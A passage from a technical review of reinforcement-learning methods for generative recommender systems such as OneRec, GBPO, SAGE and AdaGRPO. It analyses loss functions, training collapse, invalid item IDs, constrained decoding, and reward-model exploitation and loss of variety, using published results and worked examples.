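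SAGE also changes the size of the updates. It builds on GBPO, the loss that OneRec-V2 uses to limit gradients, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) test with a single reward from a teacher model in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. SAGE starts from a probability ratio *r* for the whole slate, the geometric mean of the ratios at its six positions. If one position becomes twice as probable and the others don't change, *r* is the sixth root of 2, or 1.12. The gradient's multiplier is *r*/Φ, and Φ depends on the slate:

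- For a slate with a positive advantage, GBPO limits the multiplier to 1. SAGE allows up to 1.3, so that new or rarely shown items can gain probability faster.
- For a slate with a negative advantage, SAGE aims for a larger multiplier if the slate is less varied than the recent average.

The printed formulas do neither. For positive slates with *r* above 1.3, Φ is 1/1.3, which makes the multiplier 1.3*r*. It keeps growing with *r* instead of stopping at 1.3. For negative slates, the formula is

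Φ = max(1, (1 − *r*)/λ)

where λ is at least 1 and rises when variety is low. Since *r* is positive, (1 − *r*)/λ is always less than 1, so Φ is always 1 and variety has no effect. The code behind the results presumably differs from these formulas. The boost also depends only on *r*, so it isn't specific to new items.

Xie and colleagues tested SAGE on three Amazon datasets, with both their text-based model and a version of OneRec that uses semantic IDs. Cold recall covers only the 20% of items with the fewest interactions.

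| Model | Beauty, NDCG@10 | Sports, NDCG@10 | Toys, NDCG@10 | Beauty, cold recall | Sports, cold recall | Toys, cold recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec-V2 with GBPO | 0.0550 | 0.0317 | 0.0581 | 0.0326 | 0.0282 | 0.0365 |
| OneRec with SAGE | 0.0557 | 0.0297 | 0.0583 | 0.0619 | 0.0713 | 0.0695 |
| Text-based model with SAGE | 0.0590 | 0.0339 | 0.0622 | 0.0487 | 0.0460 | 0.0522 |

Comparing the first two rows best isolates the effect of SAGE. SAGE barely changed NDCG@10 on two datasets and lowered it by 6% on the third, but it at least roughly doubled cold recall. The text-based model was more accurate than the models in both rows, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the language model, not SAGE.

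In an ablation on the beauty data, replacing decoupling with a weighted sum lowered the text-based model's NDCG@10 by 10%, to about 0.053, which is below the OneRec-V2 baseline. Removing the boost halved cold recall, and removing the variety penalty reduced the variety of recommended categories by 22%.

The 10% drop in NDCG@10 is the clearest evidence that decoupling helps a recommender, but it is weak. It comes from one dataset and can't distinguish objective domination from reward-signal collapse. A weighted sum with better weights might have done as well. The paper presents decoupling as a way to balance clicks and watch time, but Amazon's review data contain neither, and the paper doesn't specify which rewards the experiments used. Some of its figures also can't be right. On the beauty data, the model with only supervised fine-tuning has a recall of 0.029 in the first five results but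 0.023 in the first ten. Recall can't fall as the list gets longer. On the sports data, OneRec with SAGE has a higher recall for rarely bought items (0.071) than for all items (0.054), which would be surprising.

*Recommendation as Generation* applies decoupling at a much larger scale, in Kuaishou's advertising. A recommender predicts semantic IDs for the content and style a user would like, and other models then create a matching video instead of retrieving an existing one. Training uses three kinds of reward: user feedback, how well the video matches the predicted interest, and video quality. The system standardises each with GDPO because their scales differ.

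*Recommendation as Generation* treats user feedback as the objective and the other two rewards as constraints. Each constraint has a multiplier that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once it complies. A PID controller adjusts the multipliers according to the size of the current violation, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. This addresses a limitation of decoupling, which gives quality the same influence whether or not the videos are already good enough. The quality constraint needs raw scores, though, because standardised scores average zero in every group and so can't show whether quality meets a minimum.

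In live tests, the system raised advertising revenue by up to 1.87% over a strong production recommender. Those tests compared made-to-order videos with existing ones, so they give very little evidence of how much the decoupling or the constraints contributed.

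## Unstable updates and invalid recommendations

The best-studied cause of training collapse in recommenders is the negative advantage, which makes a sampled item less probable. The updates follow the gradient of log π, where π is the item's probability, and they have no natural end point because log π can fall without limit. Positive advantages are safer because their updates shrink as the item's probability approaches 1.

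### How hard an update pushes

The simplest case is a probability ratio of 1. This happens when the policy has only just sampled the item, or when nobody knows the old probability and the team sets the ratio to 1, as Kuaishou does for videos from its traditional pipeline. The loss for one example is then

−*A* · π / sg(π)

where sg ("stop gradient") tells the training software to treat the denominator as a constant. The gradient is

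−*A* · (1/π) · ∂π/∂θ

where θ stands for the model's weights. The factor 1/π is 10 for a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 for a probability of 0.001. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, this is reasonable for a positive example, since an unlikely good item has plenty of room to rise. A negative example with a probability of 0.001 has almost no room left to fall, yet it gets the same huge factor.

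Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, avoids this. Its loss for a negative example is −log(1 − π), so the factor is 1/(1 − π). This is 1.11 when the probability π is 0.1 and 1.001 when it is 0.001.

The factor of 1,000 is misleading on its own, though, because ∂π/∂θ shrinks along with π. The model gives each code a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A small rise in a code's logit raises its probability by π(1 − π) times as much, which cancels the 1/π. For an advantage of −1, the downward push on the logit is:

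| Probability | Ratio objective | BCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

So at a ratio of 1, the push on the logit stays bounded, but it continues however unlikely the code becomes. Repeated pushes can still drive the weights to extreme values. Since all the codes share those weights, this can also disturb unpenalised recommendations.

### ECPO and GBPO

For negative advantages, GRPO puts no limit on the ratio, so the push can explode. OneRec's ECPO (early clipped GRPO) limits it by replacing the old probability with

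π′ = max( π_old, sg(π) / (1 + ε + δ) )

OneRec sets δ to 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the ratio can't exceed 1.3. For the desk lamp whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.05, ECPO therefore multiplies the push by 1.3 instead of 2.5. Updates for positive advantages are unchanged.

In their study of how reinforcement learning affects retrieval, Chen and colleagues use each group for only one update, so the ratio is always 1. They point out that ECPO would then give the same policy gradient as GRPO, as would other methods that only redefine the ratio or its clipping.

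OneRec-V2 learns from many logged videos with a ratio of 1, so it needed a different solution. GBPO (gradient-bounded policy optimisation) drops the clipping and uses the loss −*A* · π/π′, where

- for a positive advantage, π′ = max( π_old, sg(π) )
- for a negative advantage, π′ = max( π_old, 1 − sg(π) )

For a disliked video with a probability of 0.001, the denominator is 0.999, so the gradient is the same as BCE's. In the report's plots of training on negative examples, gradients are much steadier with GBPO than with ratio clipping. The live comparison of training with and without OneRec's own recommendations used GBPO in both groups, so it doesn't show how much GBPO contributed.

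GBPO's stability has drawbacks. For an unlikely item with a negative advantage, 1 − π is nearly always larger than π_old, so the loss doesn't depend on the old probability and no longer corrects for how often the old system showed the item. The model also learns very little from a dislike if it already gave the video a low probability. For items with a positive advantage, the multiplier can't exceed 1, and Xie and colleagues blame this limit for holding back new items.

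### A second paper on the same method

Zheng and colleagues also propose a method called GBPO in their 2026 study of policy-gradient losses for recommenders. It uses the same denominators as OneRec-V2's GBPO, and 11 of the study's 14 authors also worked on the OneRec-V2 report. Zheng and colleagues cite that report but don't credit it for GBPO. Their study is best read as a fuller analysis and test of the same method, largely by the people who developed it.

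The main change is a version for whole IDs that uses the geometric mean of the code probabilities. If each of a video's three codes has a probability of 0.2, the ID's probability is 0.008, but the geometric mean is 0.2. When the advantage is negative, using the geometric mean makes the update to each code about ten times as strong as using the ID's probability would, so dislikes have more effect.

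Zheng and colleagues identify three problems with earlier losses. Clipping sets the gradient to zero for some samples, negative updates can grow without limit, and the size of an update depends on how much a probability has changed rather than how high it is now. The table shows the push on one code's logit when the advantage is −1 and ε is 0.2. GPPO and Dual-Clip PPO are variants of PPO that modify its clipping.

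| Method | Probability rose from 0.01 to 0.05 | Stayed at 0.001 | Fell from 0.04 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.75 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ECPO | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dual-Clip PPO | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| GPPO | 4.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GBPO | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Only GBPO's gradient becomes small whenever the code is unlikely. The zero gradients in the last column seem harmless, since the code's probability has already halved. They matter more in the first column, where Dual-Clip PPO applies no correction to a bad code whose probability has risen fivefold.

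The experiments used small models trained from scratch on item tokens. A frozen ranking model scored 32 candidates per user, and the five with the highest scores earned a reward of 1. Zheng and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if its validation HR@10 fell more than 0.02 below its previous best. That margin is at least a fifth of the scores here. The table gives average HR@10 over three runs with TIGER. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips one ratio for the whole ID instead of one for each code.

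| Dataset | SFT | GRPO | GSPO | GBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0682 | 0.0734 | 0.0761 | 0.0775 |
| Toys | 0.0583 | 0.0608 | 0.0715 | 0.0771 |
| Sports | 0.0391 | 0.0417 | 0.0444 | 0.0478 |
| Steam games | 0.0759 | 0.0883 | 0.0908 | 0.0901 |

All 60 runs with the five competing losses collapsed, and none of the 12 GBPO runs did. But the scores come from each model's best checkpoint, saved before any collapse, so the collapse counts greatly overstate the loss for a team that can stop training in time. Stability matters more in a system like OneRec, which trains continuously on live data.

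GBPO's advantage in accuracy is less consistent. With HSTU, a model that predicts item numbers directly, Dual-Clip PPO had a higher HR@10 on all three Amazon datasets, despite collapses or numerical errors on each. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning was necessary. Zheng and colleagues used distillation to train TIGER to match the ranking model's preferences over the candidates directly. The distilled model beat GBPO on six of twelve measures and didn't collapse.

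The best evidence that negative updates cause the collapses is that GPPO failed within the first epoch until the team multiplied its negative gradients by 0.01. It then stayed stable with HSTU on two of the three datasets but still collapsed with TIGER. On the sports data, accuracy also fell sharply just as negative gradients began to outweigh positive ones.

These failure rates probably don't apply to typical LLM-based recommenders. The runs lasted up to 500 epochs and the main comparisons used a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model for one epoch at 0.00001. But GRPO also collapsed in Zheng and colleagues' tests with a learning rate of 0.00005.

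### The squeezing effect

When training lowers one code's probability, the other codes gain that probability unequally. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1, the upward push on each other code's logit equals that code's probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. Suppose a model chooses among five codes, one of which leads to no real item, and a single large update, with a step of twice the gradient, penalises code D.

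| Code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (valid) | 70% | 88.5% |
| B (valid) | 20% | 9.3% |
| C (valid) | 5% | 1.7% |
| D (valid, penalised) | 4% | 0.2% |
| E (invalid) | 1% | 0.3% |

In this example of the squeezing effect, B lost more than half of its probability and C about two-thirds, though the update penalised neither. D was four times as likely as the invalid code and is now only about half as likely. GBPO would have made the update about one twenty-fourth as large, so little would have changed.

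*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, traces the effect in DPO to easy negatives, which are rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. A preference pair with an easy negative has a small loss, but the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient can remain large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to GRPO and uses it to identify harmful tokens before an update.

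Squeezing made many of OneRec's recommendations at Kuaishou unusable. Three codes with 8,192 options each can form about 550 billion IDs, far more than there are videos. Before reinforcement learning, OneRec generated mostly valid IDs. After the team added ECPO, fewer than half of the IDs it generated matched a real video. The few most probable IDs might still have been valid, but OneRec generates hundreds of candidates. It therefore has to include less probable codes, where valid and invalid ones have become hard to tell apart.

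### Rewarding valid IDs

OneRec added a format reward to encourage valid IDs. It selected five of 128 generated IDs, gave each valid one an advantage of +1, and ignored the invalid ones in training. Penalising the invalid IDs would have added more negative advantages, which would have increased squeezing.

When the team chose the five most probable IDs, those five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose at first and then fell. Choosing five at random steadily raised validity across all 128 to 95%.

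The likely reason is that the model could satisfy the first version by fixing only the top of its list. Once the top five were valid, further rewards made them more probable and the other 123 less probable. With random selection, any of the 128 could be chosen, so valid IDs far down the list also earned rewards.

In live tests, the format reward increased time in the app by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%, perhaps because more of the candidates were usable. But a validity of 95% is no better than PLUM's after SFT alone, so the format reward may mostly repair damage that reinforcement learning caused.

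### Allowing only valid IDs

Constrained decoding guarantees valid IDs without training. It stores the catalogue as a prefix tree, or trie, in which each branch is a code that can come next. If the catalogue consists of black ink (7, 1, 4), toner (7, 1, 9), envelopes (7, 3, 2) and a lamp (12, 5, 5), the first code must be 7 or 12. After 7, only 1 and 3 are possible, and after (7, 1), only 4 and 9. At each step, the decoder sets the log-probability of every invalid code to minus infinity, so beam search can't choose it.

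Speed used to be the main obstacle, because an ordinary trie sits in the main processor's memory and the AI chip has to wait for it at every code. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) solves this for YouTube by turning the trie into a compact table on the chip. Each position in the trie has a number, and the table lists the codes allowed there and the position each one leads to. With 20 million videos and a 3-billion-parameter model based on Gemini, the check took 0.033 milliseconds per code, compared with 31.3 for the ordinary trie, which would have more than tripled the time needed to generate recommendations.

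The table needs about 90 megabytes per million videos, so a billion videos would need about 90 gigabytes. *FlashTrie* (Anandakumar, Mukkara and colleagues, 2026) handles a library of 800 million advertising keywords on GPUs, with up to 1,000 candidates per search and less than 3 milliseconds spent searching the trie.

A trie can also contain only part of the catalogue. YouTube used one to restrict a model to videos from the past seven days, and all of the model's recommendations came from that period. In a live test, views of such videos rose by 5.1% and the click-through rate rose by 0.15%. The test measured the benefit of adding a source of fresh videos, not of removing invalid IDs.

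During serving, constrained decoding prevents invalid IDs more reliably than the format reward, which still left 5% of IDs invalid. But it doesn't restore the probability that valid codes have lost. In Su and colleagues' method, the model calculates probabilities before the decoder blocks any codes. If the model assigns 60% to invalid codes after (7, 1) and 30% to the code for ink, ink stays at 30% after the invalid codes are blocked, and it may rank below a worse item elsewhere in the tree.

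### Valid items that drop out of the list

Chen and colleagues used constrained decoding throughout, so every recommendation was valid, but negative advantages still did damage. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with MiniOneRec's hit reward and rank penalty, then ranked the whole catalogue for each test user. These are the results for office products.

| Training | NDCG@10 | HR@50 | HR@500 |
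|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.6% | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 12.6% | 24.2% | 47.7% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 12.6% | 26.3% | 52.1% |

GRPO improved the top of the list but pushed many correct items out of the first 500. HR@500 also fell on the other four datasets, by 0.04 to 1.5 percentage points.

The damage comes from penalising plausible alternatives to the logged item, which also lowers their rank for similar users who want them. For example, black ink may appear in many users' groups but be the logged item for only a few, so training penalises it far more often than it rewards it. If ink isn't in the group of a user who wants it, it gets no reward to raise its rank again. The objective itself isn't at fault. Chen and colleagues prove that if training maximised the expected hit reward exactly, with a KL penalty, one item could overtake another only if the user was more likely to choose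 it.

To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues used only the SFT model to calculate which items would receive more penalties than rewards. After reinforcement learning, HR@500 fell by 27 points for the office shoppers whose next purchase had the worst balance of rewards and penalties, and rose by about 3 points for those whose next purchase had a positive balance. DPO caused a similar loss of 4.1 points when its rejected items came from the model's own top candidates, but no loss when they were random.

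Removing the negative advantages isn't a solution. The logged item rises to the top largely because training pushes its competitors down. Training with only positive advantages raised HR@500 by 1.2 points on office products but eliminated the gain in NDCG@10. Training with only negative ones lowered HR@500 by 19 to 21 points on the two datasets tested.

The anchoring in the table keeps the negative advantages but limits how far their effects spread. For each history, it selects 16 items outside the group that share their first code, or first two codes, with an item in it. Adding up their scores as a softmax gives one set of relative probabilities from the SFT model, *q*₀, and another from the policy, *q*. The loss becomes

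GRPO loss + 0.1 · KL(*q*₀ ‖ *q*)

The added term is zero as long as the 16 items keep their relative probabilities. The policy can still move probability from all of them to the items in the group, so the top of the list can still improve. Anchoring brought HR@500 slightly above the SFT level on the other four datasets, with no significant change in NDCG@10 compared with GRPO. The largest catalogue had 18,357 items, so it is unclear whether 16 anchors per history are enough for a platform with millions of items.

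## Exploited reward models and shrinking variety

A reward model such as OneRec's can score items that the user never saw, but it learns from reactions to items that an earlier recommender showed. Its scores are therefore least reliable for recommendations unlike those items. Training can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. It can also lead to exposure collapse, in which a few items crowd out the rest.

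### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

The old recommender showed hiking videos mostly to people who seemed to like hiking, so the reward model has data on many hikers who enjoyed them but few other viewers who skipped them. If the policy proposes a hiking video to someone who prefers cookery, the reward model may overrate it.

Even random errors in the reward model distort training, because training favours whatever scores highest. Suppose the policy samples 100 familiar videos with a true value of 0.5 and 100 unfamiliar ones with a true value of 0.4. The reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for familiar videos and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest score is 0.55 among the familiar videos and 0.65 among the unfamiliar ones, so the top-scoring video is usually one of the worse ones. Larger samples make the problem worse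 because they contain more extreme errors.

GRPO then raises the probability of the overrated video and similar ones, so later groups contain more of them. GARDO, an image-generation method covered in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), penalises images for which the reward model is uncertain and rewards variety within each batch. A recommender could do the same, but only if there is a way to tell when its reward model is uncertain.

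### Higher scores, little more time in the app

In one of Kuaishou's live tests, the reward model's scores improved much more than the time users spent in the app. The *OneRec Technical Report* compares training the item-token model on videos generated by the pre-trained model with training it on videos generated by the current policy. The predicted chance of a view was the only reward in both versions. The live figures are changes relative to Kuaishou's traditional recommender.

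| Source of training samples | Predicted view-through | Watch time | Time in app | Video views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.2262 | +5.35% | +1.51% | −13.51% |
| Current policy | 0.2389 | +6.19% | +1.56% | −13.89% |

Sampling from the current policy raised the predicted reward by 5.61%, but the gain in app time grew by only 0.05 percentage points. That is less than Kuaishou normally counts as significant, so the difference may be noise. The OneRec team calls this slight reward hacking and blames its definition of the reward.

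Watch time did rise by 0.8%, so the higher scores at least partly reflected a real improvement. The reward model may have overrated the videos that the policy discovered. Or its predictions may have been accurate, but views may be a poor proxy for time in the app, which is closer to the team's explanation. Comparing predicted and actual view rates for those videos would help show which explanation is right. A more accurate reward model would fix overrating but not a poor choice of target.

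### Narrower recommendations with the same hit rate

Tan et al. and Kong et al. both got worse recommendations when they used a conventional recommender's scores as the reward. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li et al., 2026) shows that such a reward can also narrow the range of recommendations while accuracy barely changes.

They fine-tuned the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on Amazon data for beauty products (7,819 items) and sports products (10,052 items). After SFT, they ran 400 steps of GRPO with groups of 16. The reward was the raw score from SASRec, which they had trained on the same purchase histories and then frozen.

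Li and colleagues measured variety by counting how many different items the model ranked first for at least one test user. With semantic IDs, this number fell from 1,317 to 837 on Beauty during reinforcement learning. HR@10 went from 0.0851 to 0.0843, a change that wasn't significant in any of the three runs. On Sports, the number of first-ranked items fell from 840 to 169, and HR@10 fell by 12%. When each item had a single token instead of a semantic ID, the number of first-ranked items fell by 37% on Beauty and 64% on Sports.

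Even on Beauty, HR@10 fell by 9% among test users whose next item was of middling popularity, a loss that the average hit rate did not show. On Sports, it fell by 56% for this group.

SASRec's own recommendations are much more varied. When it ranks the Beauty catalogue directly, 3,407 items come first for at least one user. Its scores therefore contain plenty of information about individual tastes, but the language model didn't learn enough of it.

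### The part of the score that ignores the user

To find out why, Li and colleagues split SASRec's score for user *u* and item *i* into two parts:

*r*(*u*, *i*) = *m*(*i*) + ε(*u*, *i*)

The item mean *m*(*i*) is the item's average score across users' histories. The residual ε(*u*, *i*) is how far this user's score is above or below that average.

Suppose there are only two users, Adam and Beth, and three products.

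| | Shampoo | Beard oil | Nail polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's score | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Beth's score | 6 | −3 | 7 |
| Item mean | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Adam's residual | 0 | 5 | −3.5 |
| Beth's residual | 0 | −5 | 3.5 |

Ranking by score puts beard oil first for Adam and nail polish first for Beth. But a policy that can't yet tell them apart gets the highest average reward by recommending shampoo to both. The policy learns this easily because the same change to its weights raises the reward for every user. The residuals are harder to learn because a change that raises the reward for Adam lowers it for Beth. This probably explains how a varied scorer can train a repetitive policy, although the experiments don't test the explanation directly.

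GRPO's normalisation subtracts one user's average reward across several items, so it doesn't remove the item mean, which is an item's average reward across many users.

Per-item centring subtracts each item's mean score across users, *m*(*i*), from its score and uses the residual as the reward. Any product recommended to everyone then receives an average reward of zero, so the policy has to distinguish between users to get a higher reward.

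Centring still favours items whose scores vary a lot. In the example, beard oil can earn 5 but nail polish only 3.5. Per-item standardisation therefore also divides by the item's standard deviation σ(*i*):

(*r*(*u*, *i*) − *m*(*i*)) / max(σ(*i*), *s*₀)

Beard oil and nail polish now each earn a reward of 1 when the policy recommends them to the right person. The floor *s*₀ prevents division by a tiny number for items like shampoo, which get nearly the same score from everyone.

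Li and colleagues calculated these averages and standard deviations once, from 4,000 histories, before reinforcement learning began. Using 500 histories worked almost as well for centring. The results below are for semantic IDs and are averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Beauty, HR@10 | Beauty, first-ranked items | Sports, HR@10 | Sports, first-ranked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
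| SASRec score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Item mean only | 0.0318 | 32 | 0.0306 | 15 |
| Residual only (centring) | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |
| Standardised residual | 0.0818 | 1,915 | 0.0464 | 1,652 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 | 0.0476 | 840 |
| Hit reward plus rank penalty | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 0.0495 | 788 |
| SASRec score, KL penalty × 10 | 0.0843 | 847 | 0.0426 | 192 |
| SASRec score minus popularity penalty | 0.0852 | 1,377 | 0.0447 | 349 |

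The model ranked only 32 different items first on Beauty when trained on the item mean alone, compared with 1,830 when trained on the residual alone. Doubling the item mean's contribution resulted in 358 different first-ranked items, and halving it resulted in 1,349. Correcting only the 79 Beauty items with the highest means closed about 30% of the gap between the raw score and full centring.

### Ruling out other explanations

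Random rewards hardly changed the number of different items ranked first, so the sampling and updating procedure doesn't narrow recommendations by itself. The hit reward with ReRe's rank penalty, which the study calls the rule reward, increased that number on Beauty and lowered it by 6% on Sports. The policy trained with this reward had a learning rate more than three times as high, so it could drift more.

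Raising the KL penalty's coefficient tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, barely helped. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 for mathematics, so a stronger penalty might have more effect, but it would also hold back useful changes.

A method called HiLaR standardises each user's scores across the catalogue and clips extreme ones. Doing this left 699 different items ranked first on Beauty, fewer than with the raw score. It could hardly have helped, because GRPO already standardises the rewards for each user, so only the clipping changes the advantages.

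Subtracting a penalty for popular items worked better. On Beauty, it led to more distinct items being ranked first than SFT alone, with no loss in HR@10. Centring increased variety further, but Li and colleagues tried only two strengths of popularity penalty, and a stronger one might have matched it. Item means reflect more than popularity, since the number of purchases explains 38% of their variation on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

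GRPO can also reduce variety when the reward treats several answers alike. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with three correct tokens. By chance, the model samples one of them more often. That token then gets more updates and becomes more probable, so the model samples it even more often. Eventually the model produces only that one correct token. A recommender could settle in the same way on one of several items that suit a user equally well. But this can't fully explain Li and colleagues' results, because GRPO with a centred reward made recommendations more varied.

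### What the corrections cost

On Beauty, centring lowered HR@10 from 0.0843 with the raw score to 0.0813, a significant drop in all three runs. Some products suit nearly everyone, so the item mean contains useful information, and removing it makes popular items harder to predict. Removing only half of the mean looks like a better compromise. It gave a higher HR@10 than full centring on both Beauty (0.0850) and Sports (0.0456), though fewer distinct items ranked first.

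More variety doesn't always improve recommendations. With a two-tower model as the scorer instead, standardisation raised the number of different items ranked first on Sports from 412 to 3,079 but lowered HR@10 from 0.0475 to 0.0392.

With semantic IDs, the simpler hit reward had a higher HR@10 than the corrected rewards on both datasets, and its recommendations on Beauty were nearly as varied. With single-token IDs, the corrected rewards had a higher HR@10 on Sports but not on Beauty. The study therefore makes a good case for correcting a collaborative reward if one is used, but a weaker case for using one instead of the hit reward.

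The basic pattern held for all four scoring models that Li and colleagues tried, and for language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on the Beauty dataset. The experiments show that the item mean can cause a collapse, but not how much of the original collapse it caused. There was no live test, so they also don't show whether users would prefer the more varied recommendations. The experiments didn't cover production reward models such as OneRec's P-Score, which learn from several kinds of response.

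Accuracy might also fall more with longer training. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate about 30 times as high and saw HR@10 fall by about half with a collaborative reward. In Li and colleagues' experiments with single-token IDs, models trained at higher learning rates ranked fewer different items first.

### Using the reward only where it discriminates

A team can also keep the reward unchanged and ignore it when it seems unreliable. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Its method, AdaGRPO, trains a language model that generates semantic IDs. The reward is the click prediction from a production ranking model, which was trained on products users were shown.

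Xu and colleagues first checked whether the ranker could improve on the policy's own ordering by comparing where each placed the logged item among 50 candidates for each history. The average position was 15.8 for the policy and 15.3 for the ranker, so the ranker added almost nothing overall. But in the 42% of cases where the policy put the item outside its top third, the ranker moved it up by an average of 11.4 places. This implies that it moved the item down by an average of about 7.5 places in the other 58%.

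Part of this pattern would appear even if the ranker ordered the candidates at random. In the hard cases, the policy's average position for the item was 30.1. Random shuffling would bring that to about 25.5, which accounts for nearly 5 of the 11.4 places gained. The ranker's average position of 18.7 is still much better than chance.

AdaGRPO applies the supervised loss to every example and adds the GRPO loss only if the example passes two checks:

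- **Difficulty.** The policy ranks the logged item outside the top third of a group of 50.
- **Discrimination.** The ranker puts the logged item in its top 16 and puts five items generated for other users below 45th place.

In the analysis of candidates, only 11.6% of cases met both conditions. The figures below are from the end of training.

| Training | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
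| SFT only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO plus supervised loss | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty check only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both checks | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the predicted click score of the first ten results by 9% while their hit rate (HR@10) fell, a clear case of reward hacking. AdaGRPO reversed the fall. Its HR@10 peaked at 12.18% partway through training, but the final figures are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on choosing the best point in training.

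Most of AdaGRPO's advantage over the fixed mixture came from the difficulty check, and the discrimination check added only 0.15 percentage points to HR@10. Both checks also reduce the total amount of reinforcement learning. Applying GRPO to a random 12% of examples would help show how much the choice of examples matters.

A breakdown by difficulty casts some doubt on the size of the gain. Xu and colleagues divide the test cases into five equal groups, so the average across the groups should match the overall result. But AdaGRPO leads the fixed mixture by only 0.05 points when averaged across the groups, compared with 0.57 points in the main results.

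In a week-long live test, AdaGRPO raised product page views by 0.43%, the click-through rate by 0.27% and the number of product categories shown by 0.25%. An earlier test of the fixed mixture found no significant gain in page views or clicks. The tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they don't directly compare the methods.

The discrimination check tests whether the ranker can recognise a logged item and reject items meant for other people, but not whether it can judge a plausible product that nobody has shown the user. Xu and colleagues also haven't solved reward hacking at scale. They kept the training data to about 175,000 histories, partly because hit rates dropped sharply when they trained standard GRPO on more data.

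### Building the behaviour signal into the generator

*OxygenREC-v2*, from another JD.com team, removes the reward model. It argues that an external ranker scores unfamiliar recommendations unreliably and enters training too late, after the generator has learned to propose the same products whether the goal is a click or a sale.

OxygenREC-v2 is an item-token model with 3 billion parameters that gets information about the user's intent from a separate language model. During supervised training, a special token before each target item records whether the user clicked on it, added it to the cart or bought it. Purchases count more in the loss than clicks. At serving time, JD.com sets the token to the behaviour it wants to encourage.

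The token changes which products the model proposes. With the token set to "order", the first 512 candidates included a correct item in 53.0% of purchase cases and 34.5% of click cases. Changing it to "click" lowered the purchase figure to 48.3% and raised the click figure to 43.0%.

The next stage of training combines two signals without a reward model:

1. The model generates several lists, and the training code scores each by how many of its codes match the log, with more weight on early codes. Only the best list becomes more probable.
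2. A version of the same model also sees up to two items that the user went on to click on or buy. The ordinary model learns to imitate its predictions for that list, mainly at the positions where this better-informed version is very certain or very uncertain.

The team compared this approach with adding an external reward model to the previous system, OxygenREC-v1.

| Training | HR@1 | HR@512 | Recall@512 |
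|---|---|---|---|
| OxygenREC-v1 | 4.62% | 43.24% | 34.95% |
| OxygenREC-v1 with external reward model | 5.54% | 43.09% | 36.24% |
| OxygenREC-v2, supervised training only | 5.52% | 43.65% | 36.20% |
| OxygenREC-v2, full method | 5.64% | 44.14% | 36.39% |

The full method did best on all three measures, but most of the improvement in HR@1 and recall came from supervised training. Supervised training nearly matched the external reward model on those two measures and beat it on HR@512. The offline tests of the behaviour token may overstate the method's performance, because they set the token to the response that actually followed, which a live system can't know in advance.

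In five live tests, the supervised changes increased the rate at which users clicked and then bought by 1.6% to 4.4%. Only one live test, on product pages, covered the later stage of training. In that test, sales rose by a barely significant 4.25% (*p* = 0.048), and the change in the purchase rate wasn't significant.

With no reward model, the policy can't exploit a ranker's mistakes, but its reward again depends on matching the log. None of the tests measured how varied the recommendations were.

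### When OneRec-V2 served every request

Learning from real reactions, as the deployed OneRec-V2 does, doesn't guarantee variety either. In its main live test, the model handled only a quarter of the experimental group's requests. Kuaishou ran another test on 1% of traffic, in which OneRec-V2 handled all of them. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives these changes relative to the first OneRec:

| Metric | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
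|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.4% | +1.0% |
| Likes | +15.0% | +12.8% |
| Follows | +15.8% | +21.4% |
| Comments | +29.2% | +17.0% |
| Views of cold-start videos | −44.7% | −36.7% |
| Cluster density | +11.7% | +7.9% |

People used the apps more and interacted far more often, but views of new videos with little or no viewing history fell by more than a third on both apps, a drop the OneRec team calls a critical challenge. Cluster density, which the report doesn't define, also rose, suggesting that recommendations became more alike.

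Reinforcement learning could have contributed. Only videos that people have already watched can earn OneRec-V2's positive reward, so a new video benefits at first only through its similarity to older ones. GBPO's limit on positive updates may also slow the new video's rise.

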